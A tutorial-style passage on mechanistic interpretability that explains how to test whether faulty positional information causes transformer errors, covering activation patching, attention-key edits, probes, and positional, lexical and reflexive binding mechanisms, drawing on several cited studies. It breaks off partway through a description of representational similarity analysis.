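# Testing whether positional information causes a transformer's errors by editing attention keys and the residual stream

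## What the test asks and which parts of the model it touches

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of pieces of text, images, or both, and predicts the next piece. Most current language models are transformers, as are the vision language models that answer questions about pictures. When one of these models answers wrongly, the cause may be faulty positional information, meaning that the numbers inside the model that record where something is are wrong or too weak to use. Researchers can test this by overwriting those numbers during the computation and checking whether the model then answers correctly. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour.

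Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, asked a vision language model to finish a caption for a picture of six coloured shapes in a grid. The caption described five of the shapes and stopped where the sixth should come. The expanded version of the paper (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. The picture contains a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, the caption reads "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a", and the correct continuation is "green triangle".

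Suppose that the model writes "blue circle" a second time. It may have selected the wrong position, one the caption had already covered, and described the object there correctly. Or it may have selected the right position but mixed up the features there with the colour and shape of the neighbouring circle. Both errors produce the same words, so we can't distinguish them from the output alone, but they would probably need different remedies. Training a model to point at objects by their coordinates, which Assouel and colleagues suggest as one way forward, should help it select the right position but might do little to help it read the features there.

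### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and a patch (a small square of pixels) in an image. In the synthetic images of Assouel and colleagues, each patch is 28 pixels wide and each shape fills a two-by-two block of patches, so a red square occupies four tokens.

The model turns every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 of them. A layer has two parts. Its attention block moves information from one token to another, and its feedforward block (also called an MLP) processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write $x_i^l$ for the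 vector at token $i$ after layer $l$, and the two additions are then

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^l = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}),$$

where $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ stands for the vectors of all tokens up to and including $i$.

The running sum at each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers communicate by writing to it and reading from it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so different layers can store different information in different directions. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it.

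After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. In the caption example, the final token is the "a" that follows "a blue circle and". Information from the picture or the caption can affect the next word only if it reaches the residual stream at that token by the last layer.

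### Where attention looks and what it brings back

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens before it (and with its own) to decide where to look, and then collects the values it finds there. In the plain terms of *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the key is an index and the value holds the information itself. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote the whole operation as

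$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

For each token $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with each key $k_j$, divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the keys, and applies softmax to get weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one. The division keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$, since very large scores would make the gradient through softmax almost zero. The head then computes the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, and a final matrix maps it back into the residual stream.

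The split between keys and values matters for the test because attending to the wrong patch and reading the wrong content from the right patch can produce the same error. Suppose a head at the final token attends to two patches, one red and one blue, with scaled scores of 2 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the head's output is mostly red. Swapping only the keys swaps the weights, and the output becomes mostly blue. Swapping only the values leaves the first patch with a weight of 0.88, but its value is now blue, so the output is again mostly blue. The two edits therefore reproduce the two kinds of error separately. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that which tokens a head moves information from is completely separable from what information it moves.

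### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces chosen internal vectors in one run of a model, the recipient run, with vectors from another run, the donor run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

1. Run the model on the donor input ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and store the vector of interest, for example the output of one attention head.
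2. Run the model on the recipient input ("The Colosseum is in") without interference and record its output, which should favour Rome.
3. Run the recipient input again. When the computation reaches the chosen site, overwrite the vector there with the stored one, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Compare the outputs of steps 2 and 3. If the model now answers "Paris", the stored vector carried information that is enough to change the answer.

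For the comparison, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which is the score of the donor's answer minus the score of the recipient's answer. They then rescale it:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did not change the output, and 1 means that it made the output match the donor's. Studies of errors often use the number of correct answers instead of logits, but the measure has the same structure. The stored vector can also be a prototype, which is an average over many donor runs that share one property, such as the same target position.

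Neel Nanda's essay *Attribution Patching* describes patching the residual stream in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The donor sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The recipient sentence has "Mary" as the giver, so the correct next word is "John". Nanda replaced the recipient's residual stream with the donor's at one token and one layer at a time, covering every combination. In the early layers, only the patch at the giver's name changed the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final token. Patches at the tokens in between did little at any layer. The experiment shows where the decisive information is at each layer, but not what the model computes with it. It also can't show how the model predicts that a name should come next, because both sentences call for a name and the patch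 can change only what differs between them.

Patching the residual stream at a token copies in everything the donor run's vector encodes there, positional or not, and every later layer computes that token's queries, keys and values from the overwritten vector. Editing a key is much narrower. It changes how strongly other tokens attend to that token in that head, but not the value they collect from it. What a patch tests depends on its direction. Putting a vector from a good run into a bad one tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore good behaviour. The reverse patch tests whether the model needs the original vector, which Nanda regards as weaker evidence because there are many ways to break a computation.

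The reasoning behind the procedure comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that predates transformers and is used to estimate how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step. In Judea Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat the headaches with aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats neurons and attention heads as mediators.

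Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of changing the noun, as a proportion of the starting ratio, is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure how much of this effect passes through a particular neuron, they kept the sentence about the nurse and set that neuron to the value it takes in the sentence about the man. This is activation patching, with "man" as the donor run and "nurse" as the recipient. The effects were concentrated, and on one set of test sentences, changing 10 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

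Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace interventions of this kind on language models to 2018 and credit the work of Vig and colleagues with making them popular. They write the indirect effect of a mediator $z$ on an output measure $m$, for an input $x$, as

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)),$$

where $z_1$ is the value that $z$ takes by itself and $do(z = z_2)$ means that the experimenter sets it to $z_2$. In a repair experiment it is more convenient to reverse the sign, so that an improvement comes out positive.

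A researcher can run a network twice on the same input and change a single vector the second time, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. The distinction between direct and indirect effects also applies to the grid of shapes. When shapes in an image share colours, accuracy may fall because the model's positional information becomes less clear, and it may also fall for reasons unrelated to position. A patch that changes only the positional information measures only the part of the drop that occurs through that information.

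### Four things called position

In this literature, "position" refers to at least four quantities, and a patch may carry several at once. If each word and the comma count as one token, "circle" is the seventh token in the caption "a red square, a blue circle and a". The circle is also the second item in a list, and it has a place in the picture, such as the top right. Adding "small" before "red" makes "circle" the eighth token but doesn't change its rank in the list or its place in the picture. Moving the circle within the picture changes only its place there.

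**Token index.** A transformer has no built-in sense of order, so its designers have to supply one. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sines and cosines to each token's embedding, the vector with which the token enters the first layer:

$$PE_{(pos,2i)} = \sin\!\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right).$$

Here $pos$ is the token index, $i$ numbers the pairs of dimensions and $d$ is the length of the embedding. With this design, the index enters the residual stream before the first layer, so a patch to the stream can carry it from one run to another. Many newer models instead use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key through an angle proportional to the token index just before the attention head compares them. If a vector is patched into the residual stream of such a model, the queries and keys computed from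 it get the rotation for its new position, regardless of its original position.

**Position inferred from the causal mask.** In models that generate text, no token can attend to the tokens after it. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The mask itself provides information about the token index. If a head attends equally to all the tokens available to it, the first token gets a weight of $1/i$ at token $i$. If the first token's value also differs from the others, the head's output depends on $1/i$, and later layers could recover the index from it. Removing the embedding or the rotation therefore does not guarantee that the index is gone.

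**Order in a list.** A model can also track whether an item is first, second or third in a list, regardless of how many tokens each item takes. *Talking Heads*, a study of how the layers of language models pass information to one another, locates such an index in a three-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's activations, which have hundreds of dimensions.

**Place in an image.** Image patches have token indices, but these are a poor guide to where an object is. In an image ten patches wide that the model receives row by row, a shape in the top left corner covers tokens 1, 2, 11 and 12. Assouel and colleagues argue that vision language models build a separate index for each object, which they call a position ID and which does not depend on the object's colour or shape. They edited this index in the keys of the image patches before RoPE rotated the keys, so the edit did not change the rotation for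 the token index.

Here, a positional feature is any part of an internal vector that carries one of these four quantities. An experiment has to specify which one, because two runs that differ in the target's place may also differ in its token index or its rank in the caption.

### Three claims of rising strength

The claim that positional information explains a model's errors can mean any of three things, each requiring more evidence than the last: a positional feature can be decoded from the model's vectors, the model uses that feature, or failures of the feature cause the errors.

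Researchers usually test whether a property can be decoded with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the property from stored vectors. If a probe can use the residual stream at the final token to predict which cell of the grid holds the missing shape, the residual stream contains that information. Assouel and colleagues used a related method, representational similarity analysis, which measures the correlation between how close two runs' targets are in the picture and how similar the runs' internal vectors are.

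Neither method changes the model while it runs, so neither can show that the information affects the answer. Vig and colleagues point out that a representation may contain information by coincidence, without the model using it, and that it is hard to separate what the probe learned from what the model learned. Information also persists in the additive residual stream until some layer removes it, so a probe at layer 20 may detect something that a head at layer 12 needed but no later layer uses. A probe may also detect a different property that is correlated with the intended one. For instance, if the missing shape in the test images is usually the last one in reading order, a probe for "bottom right" could be detecting the length of the caption.

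Researchers still rely on probes when a causal test would take too much computation. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compares how models trained on text alone and models also trained on images tie attributes to objects. For the large Qwen models, the study used linear probes as a proxy because tracing the mechanism by disabling attention connections would have been too computationally demanding. Colour was easier to decode at the object's tokens in the vision-language versions than in the text-only versions. This fits the mechanism the study had traced in smaller models, which gives some reason to expect the same mechanism in the large ones, but the probes directly support only the claim about decoding.

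To show that a model uses a positional feature, an experimenter has to change the feature and see the answer change in a specific, predicted way. If an edit exchanges the positional features of two objects, a model asked for the colour of one should report the colour of the other. A drop in accuracy is not enough, because almost any large disturbance to the vectors causes one. Assouel and colleagues made this exchange in the keys of image patches, and the models did tend to name the other object's colour. But an experiment like this can succeed entirely on inputs that the model handles well, so it shows that the model depends on the feature without showing what goes wrong when the model makes errors.

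Testing whether positional information causes errors requires runs in which the model fails. Assouel and colleagues found that the positional signal was weaker in images whose shapes shared colours and forms, and that the models made more mistakes on those images. This correlation doesn't show that the weak signal caused the mistakes, because the shared features could have caused both. They might weaken the positional signal and separately make it harder for the model to read the right colour once it has found the place.

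A patch can distinguish these possibilities. The experimenter copies the positional feature from runs where it is strong into runs where it is weak, and counts how many errors disappear. The donor vector must encode the target's position but not its colour or shape, or the patch would supply the answer. When Assouel and colleagues did this with prototypes from images of clearly distinct shapes, accuracy rose in all four models they tested but remained lower than on the images of distinct shapes.

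Repairing the positional signal can reduce a model's errors even if poor positional information didn't cause them. An unusually strong and clean signal might help the model overcome a difficulty in reading features when its own positional information was already adequate. To rule this out, an experimenter needs to know which errors the positional explanation predicts and which ones rival explanations predict.

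## Defining the error and the rival explanations

Before patching anything, an experimenter must decide which outputs count as errors, choose one condition with few errors and another with many, and write down what each rival explanation predicts. If half of the outputs counted as errors have nothing to do with position, a patch that repairs every positional error will still leave half of the errors in place, and the positional explanation will look weak even though it is correct for the errors that were repaired.

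### Sorting the errors

In the caption task, where the correct continuation is "green triangle", repeating "blue circle" is only one possible error. The model may also write "blue triangle", a binding error, which joins features of different objects, or something that doesn't describe a shape at all, such as a full stop. Like "blue circle", "blue triangle" has more than one possible cause. The model might read features badly, or its attention might spread over two neighbouring objects because its positional signal is blurred.

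Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, sort errors with two numbers computed from the model's logits. One of their tasks assigns a word such as "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with $k$ filler tokens after each assignment, and then asks for the value of the first key. Another assigns three values in turn to the same key and asks for the earliest. The right answer $V$ is always a single token from a known set $\mathcal{C}$ of about 50 candidate words. If $z(x \mid W)$ is the logit of token $x$ after the prompt $W$, the two margins are

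$$\text{GateGap}(W) = \max_{v \in \mathcal{C}} z(v \mid W) - \max_{x \notin \mathcal{C}} z(x \mid W),$$

$$\text{ValueGap}(W) = z(V \mid W) - \max_{v \in \mathcal{C} \setminus \{V\}} z(v \mid W).$$

A negative GateGap means that the model's highest-scoring token isn't a candidate, so the model gives no usable answer. A positive GateGap with a negative ValueGap means that the model gives the wrong candidate. Suppose that "apple" is correct and that the logits are 6.4 for "banana", 5.1 for "apple", 4.0 for a comma and lower for every other token. GateGap is then 2.4 and ValueGap is −1.3, so the model gives the wrong candidate, "banana".

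Karim and colleagues report that wrong candidates made up 65 to 100 per cent of the errors on the two-key task, depending on the model and the distance. However, their own results include a share below that range, 59.8 per cent, for an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. The 100 per cent figure comes from Google's Gemma-2-2B, which made only about four errors in 800 trials.

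The mix of errors also depends heavily on the filler. These shares come from prompts whose filler contained the competing wrong value twelve times. With 512 filler tokens, 97.7 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's errors were wrong candidates. When the filler was a single repeated token, the share fell to 1.3 per cent, and in nearly all the errors the model gave no candidate.

A third task shows why the two kinds of error need separate counts. It assigns one value to one key and then repeats a different word many times as filler. With 256 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right value above all other candidates in 90.7 per cent of trials but gave the right answer in only 24.0 per cent, because a token from outside the candidate set usually scored higher. In most of these failures, the model had selected the right value from the candidates, so they should not be counted as failures to locate it, and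 patching the positional signal would correct few of them.

### Errors in which the right value is still present

When a model makes a wrong-candidate error, it may never have found the right value, or it may have found it and then failed to use it. Karim and colleagues looked for the right value with a linear probe on the final token's residual stream. After the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B, the probe recovered the value on 74 per cent of wrong-candidate trials, against a chance level of about 2 per cent.

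That is the best of four results. With 512 filler tokens instead of 256, the probe's accuracy was 39 per cent, and on the task with one repeatedly reassigned key it was 35 and 12 per cent. In the middle of the network, its best accuracy was 8 per cent. The choice of the last layer matters because the model computes its logits directly from that layer's vector. A value that the model almost chose still has a high logit, so the probe may be detecting little more than the runner-up.

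Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) ran a broader check in *Legible Failures*. Each prompt lists eight nouns, each paired with an action word, then adds 64 random tokens and asks for the action word paired with one of the nouns. They trained the probe on one set of trials, chose the layer on another and measured accuracy on a third, so that a lucky choice of layer could not inflate the result. Across 14 models, the probe's accuracy on wrong answers had a median of 0.29 and a maximum of 0.65, compared with 0.125 for picking one of the eight listed words at random.

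A probe could beat chance without detecting any pairing, for example by picking the word that came last. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues changed only the noun in the question, keeping the list and its order the same. A probe that relies on recency, or on which words are present, gives the same answer every time and is right once in eight. The actual probes' answers changed with the question in 15 of 16 models, and the probes beat the one-in-eight baseline by 0.37 on average.

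When the right value is decodable at the final token, the model has probably located the right item and may not need better positional information. But at the median accuracy of 0.29, the probe misses the right value on most errors, and many of those could still be failures to locate the item. A model also cannot always use the information a probe detects. *Slot Machines* (2026) finds this for information about several entities encoded at a single token.

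### Two conditions that differ in one respect

Donor runs usually come from the low-error condition and recipient runs from the high-error condition. If the two conditions differ in several respects, the donor vectors carry all of those differences into the recipient, and a successful repair doesn't show which one mattered.

A longer list could cause more errors because it contains more facts or because it takes more tokens. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used prompts with 3 to 20 facts of the form "Ann loves ale" and found that position had less influence on answers about the middle of the list as the list grew. They then padded the shorter prompts with sentences that mention no people or foods, until every prompt was as long as one with 20 facts. The results hardly changed, so the decline came from the number of facts, not the number of tokens. With 10,000 tokens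 of padding, however, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first fact.

Token index must also be separated from order in the list. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a direction in the residual stream of Meta's Llama2-7B along which a box's value increases with its rank in a list of boxes. To check that the direction didn't simply encode token index, they put phrases such as "I see that" at the front of the prompt, which shifts the index but not the order. The value along the direction barely correlated with the length of the phrase. They also repeated a dummy clause so that boxes of different rank had the same token index, and the direction still separated them by rank.

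For their patching experiments, Karim and colleagues built pairs of prompts with the same keys and values at the same token positions. The prompts differed only in their filler, which was random tokens in the donor and included the wrong value twelve times in the recipient. The comparison is well controlled, but the extra copies make the wrong value both more frequent and more recent, so comparing the prompts can't separate the effects of frequency and recency.

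Karim and colleagues' most striking result is less informative about cause. Restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. Restating it makes the right value closer to the question, more frequent and more recent at the same time. The improvement shows that the model can do the task when the information is nearby, but it fits a positional explanation no better than several others. They also describe two controls, one that inserts irrelevant statements in the same format and one that restates the wrong value, but report results only for the correct restatement.

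For pictures, the images with distinct and with shared features that Assouel and colleagues used serve as the two conditions.

### Three ways to find an item in a list

The most serious rivals to a positional explanation are other ways the model could find the same item. Suppose a prompt lists several people and what each loves, then asks what Tim loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms that could produce the answer.

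- **Positional.** The model works out that Tim is in the fourth fact and retrieves the food from the fourth fact.
- **Lexical.** The model keeps the name "Tim" and retrieves the food that goes with that name, wherever it is in the list.
- **Reflexive.** The model holds a pointer to the food itself, "tea", and follows the pointer to that word in the list.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reviews these mechanisms by what the model stores. Let $e_g$ be the name and $b_g$ the food in fact $g$, and let $g^*$ be the fact the question is about. The positional mechanism stores the index $g^*$. The lexical mechanism stores $Z = e_{g^*}$ and returns the $b_g$ for which $e_g = Z$. The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to $b_{g^*}$.

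The model needs a pointer to the answer because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't record what Tim loves because "tea" comes later. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching the list for a person marked with "tea". It can instead attach a pointer to Tim at the token "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves this pointer and copies it to the final token, where attention follows it back to "Tim".

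All three mechanisms lead to the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so neither correct behaviour nor a badly designed patch helps determine which one the model used.

### Why the donor must not change position and content together

For example, a recipient prompt might say that Ann loves ale and Joe loves jam, then ask what Ann loves. The donor prompt lists the same two facts but asks what Joe loves. Suppose the model answers "jam" after the experimenter copies the donor's residual stream at the final token into the recipient. The donor vector could have held the index "second", the name "Joe" or a pointer to "jam". Changing the question changed all three, and any of them would have produced the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't establish that the patch moved the model's attention from the first fact to the second.

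An image experiment has the same flaw if the donor's target differs from the recipient's in both place and colour.

A model can answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly by selecting the wrong option, or by selecting the right option and giving the wrong letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated these steps by shuffling the letters while leaving the order of the options unchanged. Just after the last option, in the middle layers, their probe could identify the position of the correct option but not its new letter. The letter became decodable only close to the answer.

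They also patched the residual stream at the line break after each option. Donor and recipient arranged letters and contents differently, so they had to choose whether to patch each donor vector into the recipient option with the same content or the one with the same letter. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when the contents had moved, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the patch fully restored the donor's answer.

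| What the patch copied | Matched by content | Matched by letter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Only the component along a correctness probe's direction | −0.28 | 0.75 |

The decisive information seems to belong to the option's content when the whole vector is patched, but to its letter when only the single component is patched. Wong and colleagues suggest that the vector mixes detailed information about the content with a simpler signal tied to the letter. An experimenter who ran only one of the four patches could have defended either conclusion, depending on which one they ran.

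### A pair of prompts that separates the mechanisms

To tell the three mechanisms apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues rearranged the names and foods so that the donor's index, name and answer lead to three different facts in the recipient. Each mechanism would then produce a different word.

| Place in the list | Recipient | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
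| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| The question is about | Tim | Ann |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The experimenter patches the donor's residual stream at the final token into the recipient at a chosen layer. The recipient's list stays as it was, and its answer shows what the copied vector contained:

- **"Jam"** indicates the positional mechanism. In the donor, Ann was in the second fact, and the second fact in the recipient is about jam.
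- **"Ale"** indicates the lexical mechanism. The donor's question was about Ann, and in the recipient Ann loves ale.
- **"Pie"** indicates the reflexive mechanism. The donor's answer was pie, and the pointer leads to "pie" in the recipient.
- **"Tea"** means that the patch had no effect, since this is the recipient's original answer.

"Pie" could also mean that the donor had already retrieved its answer, so that the patch copied the word itself and not a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the donor with "cod". The model should then output "cod" if the patch copies the answer, but not if it copies a pointer, because "cod" doesn't occur in the recipient. When they patched Gemma-2-2B-it at the last layer before retrieval, the model didn't output "cod", but when they patched one layer later, it did. The earlier vector therefore held a pointer, and the later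 one held the answer.

*Seeing to Generalize* warns that an answer of the reflexive type may show only that the model had already stored the answer at an earlier step, and it treats the earliest layer with a strong effect as the best evidence of the mechanism. The warning applies to any study that uses the same test.

Other pairs change one property at a time. In one pair, the recipient lists a pen in box A and then a ball in box Q, and the question is which box holds the ball. The donor states the same two facts in the opposite order, so each box keeps its object but changes its place in the order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the vectors at "A" and "Q" from the donor to the same letters in the recipient. The vector at "A" now indicates second place, so a model that selects the second box answers "A", while a model that relies on which object goes with which box still answers "Q". A companion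 pair keeps the boxes in the same order and swaps the objects, which reverses the predictions.

### How much position explains

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the test on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters, using prompts that each contained 20 groups of items. The pattern was similar in all nine. When the donor's index pointed to the beginning or end of the list, the models followed position almost exclusively. When it pointed to the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers in Gemma-2-2B-it, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive one dominated when the answer came first.

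Some answers matched none of the three predictions. They clustered around the position that the donor's index indicated and became rarer with distance from it. If the index indicated the ninth group, for instance, the model might answer from the eighth or the tenth. The positional signal in the middle of the list was therefore present but imprecise.

To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula for the score $Y_i$ of the item in group $i$:

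$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to (2, 1 and 3 in the example). The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each add a fixed amount to a single group. The weights and the width come from data on 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$.

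The combined formula's probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to those Gemma-2-2B-it assigned to the items, where 1 means identical distributions. The paper's abstract reports this as "95% agreement", which refers to the match between probabilities, not the share of answers predicted correctly. A formula that puts all the probability on the positional index scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

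The low score of 0.44 applies only to a perfectly sharp positional signal, which gets no credit for near misses, so it understates the influence of position. The formula scored between 0.69 and 0.84 with only the bell curve, depending on where the answer was in its group, and about 0.67 with only the other two terms. Position is therefore a major but imprecise influence on these models.

The figure of 20 per cent also needs qualifying, because the test deliberately makes the mechanisms disagree and so measures which one the model follows when they conflict. In an ordinary prompt they agree, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues aligned the positional signal with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer those two indicated. The weak positional signal in the middle of long lists is a plausible cause of errors there, but since the models handle these prompts well, the test doesn't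 measure how many errors it causes.

### How the mix varies between models

A positional explanation is more plausible for some models than for others. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied the same three-way test to 22 models and 29 tasks. Thirteen of the models are uniform, meaning they use RoPE the same way in every layer. The other nine are hybrids that vary the encoding between layers, for instance by omitting it from the layers that attend to the whole text. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was at least 0.59 in every uniform model and at most 0.53 in every hybrid. The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three in all the uniform models and in none of the hybrids.

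Since these models also differ in size and training data, Enouen and Galhotra repeated the test on three small models that differed only in their attention and encoding. The ratio was 0.30 with uniform RoPE and 0.14 in the hybrid. A version that restricted half of the layers to nearby tokens but kept RoPE everywhere had a ratio of 0.40, so removing RoPE from the other layers caused the drop. The hybrid design was better at retrieving several items at once but worse when the prompt contained similar keys, which should be difficult for a model that searches by name.

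Their ratio leaves out answers that match none of the mechanisms. If those answers cluster around the indicated position, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, the ratio understates the influence of position.

Training on images can also change how much a model relies on position. *Seeing to Generalize* trained a 12-layer transformer to answer questions about lists of coloured shapes in text. The model learned lists of up to eight shapes perfectly but averaged only 37.2 per cent accuracy on longer lists. After further training on pictures of the shapes, and then on text again, its accuracy on the longer text lists rose to 69.5 per cent. The patching test showed that the text-only model relied almost entirely on position in its last layer, whereas the model trained on images relied mainly on symbolic binding, the study's name for the lexical mechanism.

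The proposed reason is that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position among the image tokens doesn't help with the task and the model has to match by content. Pictures also produce much longer sequences, which could have helped on their own. Lengthening the text-only training sequences with filler raised accuracy to 57.5 per cent, so longer sequences explain part of the gain but not all of it.

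In large models, the shift is a matter of degree. *Seeing to Generalize* compared three text-only Qwen models with their vision-language versions and measured the ratio of symbolic to positional answers.

| Generation | Text-only model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

All the text-only models were above 1, so symbolic answers outnumbered positional ones before any training on images. Enouen and Galhotra tested the same sizes of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 but found more positional than lexical answers. The choice of tasks and layers probably explains much of this conflict. Enouen and Galhotra pooled 29 tasks, and they note that one of them, about objects in boxes, strongly favours lexical answers. An experimenter therefore has to measure the mix of answer types on the task in which the errors occur, rather than rely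 on a published figure.

The prompt format can matter too. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined Gemma models on prompts in which someone removes an object from a box. The removal also affected the models' predictions for neighbouring boxes, as would be expected if the positional signal were blurred, but this effect was much weaker when the prompt began with two worked examples. Donor and recipient prompts should therefore contain the same number of examples.

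None of this rules out position IDs in vision language models. The shift towards symbolic binding concerns the order of items in a text, while the position IDs that Assouel and colleagues describe index places in an image. A model could match names by content when processing a list and still use location to keep track of objects in an image.

### What each explanation predicts

With the errors sorted and the rivals identified, the experimenter can write down what each explanation predicts before running any repair.

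| Explanation | Wrong answers it predicts | Effect of correcting position alone |
|---|---|---|
| The positional signal is wrong or blurred | Items close to the right one in the list or picture | Most of the errors disappear |
| The model confuses similar names | Items with names like the one in the question, at any distance | Small, unless position outweighs the name |
| The model finds the right place but misreads the features there | Mixtures of features from different objects | Little or none |
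| A recent or frequent value attracts the model | The latest or most repeated value | Uncertain, since a strong positional signal might outweigh the attraction |
| The model doesn't give an answer in the expected form | A token outside the candidate set | Little or none |

The positional explanation also predicts that errors should be more common in some parts of a list than others, but the evidence is divided on which parts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional signal is strong at both ends and weakest in the middle, which would make errors more likely in the middle. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) also finds that models locate facts by their order of mention, but reports that the internal addresses of later facts lie closer together, which would make errors more likely towards the end.

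A well-chosen question can make each explanation predict a different wrong answer. For example, the question could ask about the fifth of 20 items, with the fifteenth given a name similar to the fifth's. A blurred positional signal should then produce answers from the fourth or sixth item, confusion of names should produce the fifteenth, and a preference for recent items should produce the twentieth. A question about the second-to-last item would be worse, because the last item is both its neighbour and the most recent one, so choosing it would fit two explanations. With the fifth item as the target, a model that picked one of the 19 wrong items at random would choose a direct neighbour about 11 per cent of the time, so even a moderate excess of neighbours would be detectable over a few hundred errors.

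## Choosing the layers, heads and tokens

A patch can repair a positional error only at a site where the positional feature exists and later layers have yet to use it. There are many candidate sites. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the vision language models that Assouel and colleagues studied, has 28 layers with 28 attention heads each, or 784 heads at every token. Researchers usually narrow the search to layers and tokens whose vectors vary with position, then patch those sites on inputs the model handles well, to see whether the answer changes as predicted.

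### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from brain research. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that RSA describes a representation by the distances between the response patterns that different stimuli produce. Because these distances record only which stimuli the system treats as alike, a researcher can use them to compare a network layer with a hypothesis about it, even though the two have nothing else in common. Assouel and colleagues applied RSA to the caption task.

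1. Run the model on many images whose captions leave out one object, and store the residual stream at a chosen token in every layer.
2. For one layer, compute the cosine similarity between the stored vectors of every pair of runs.
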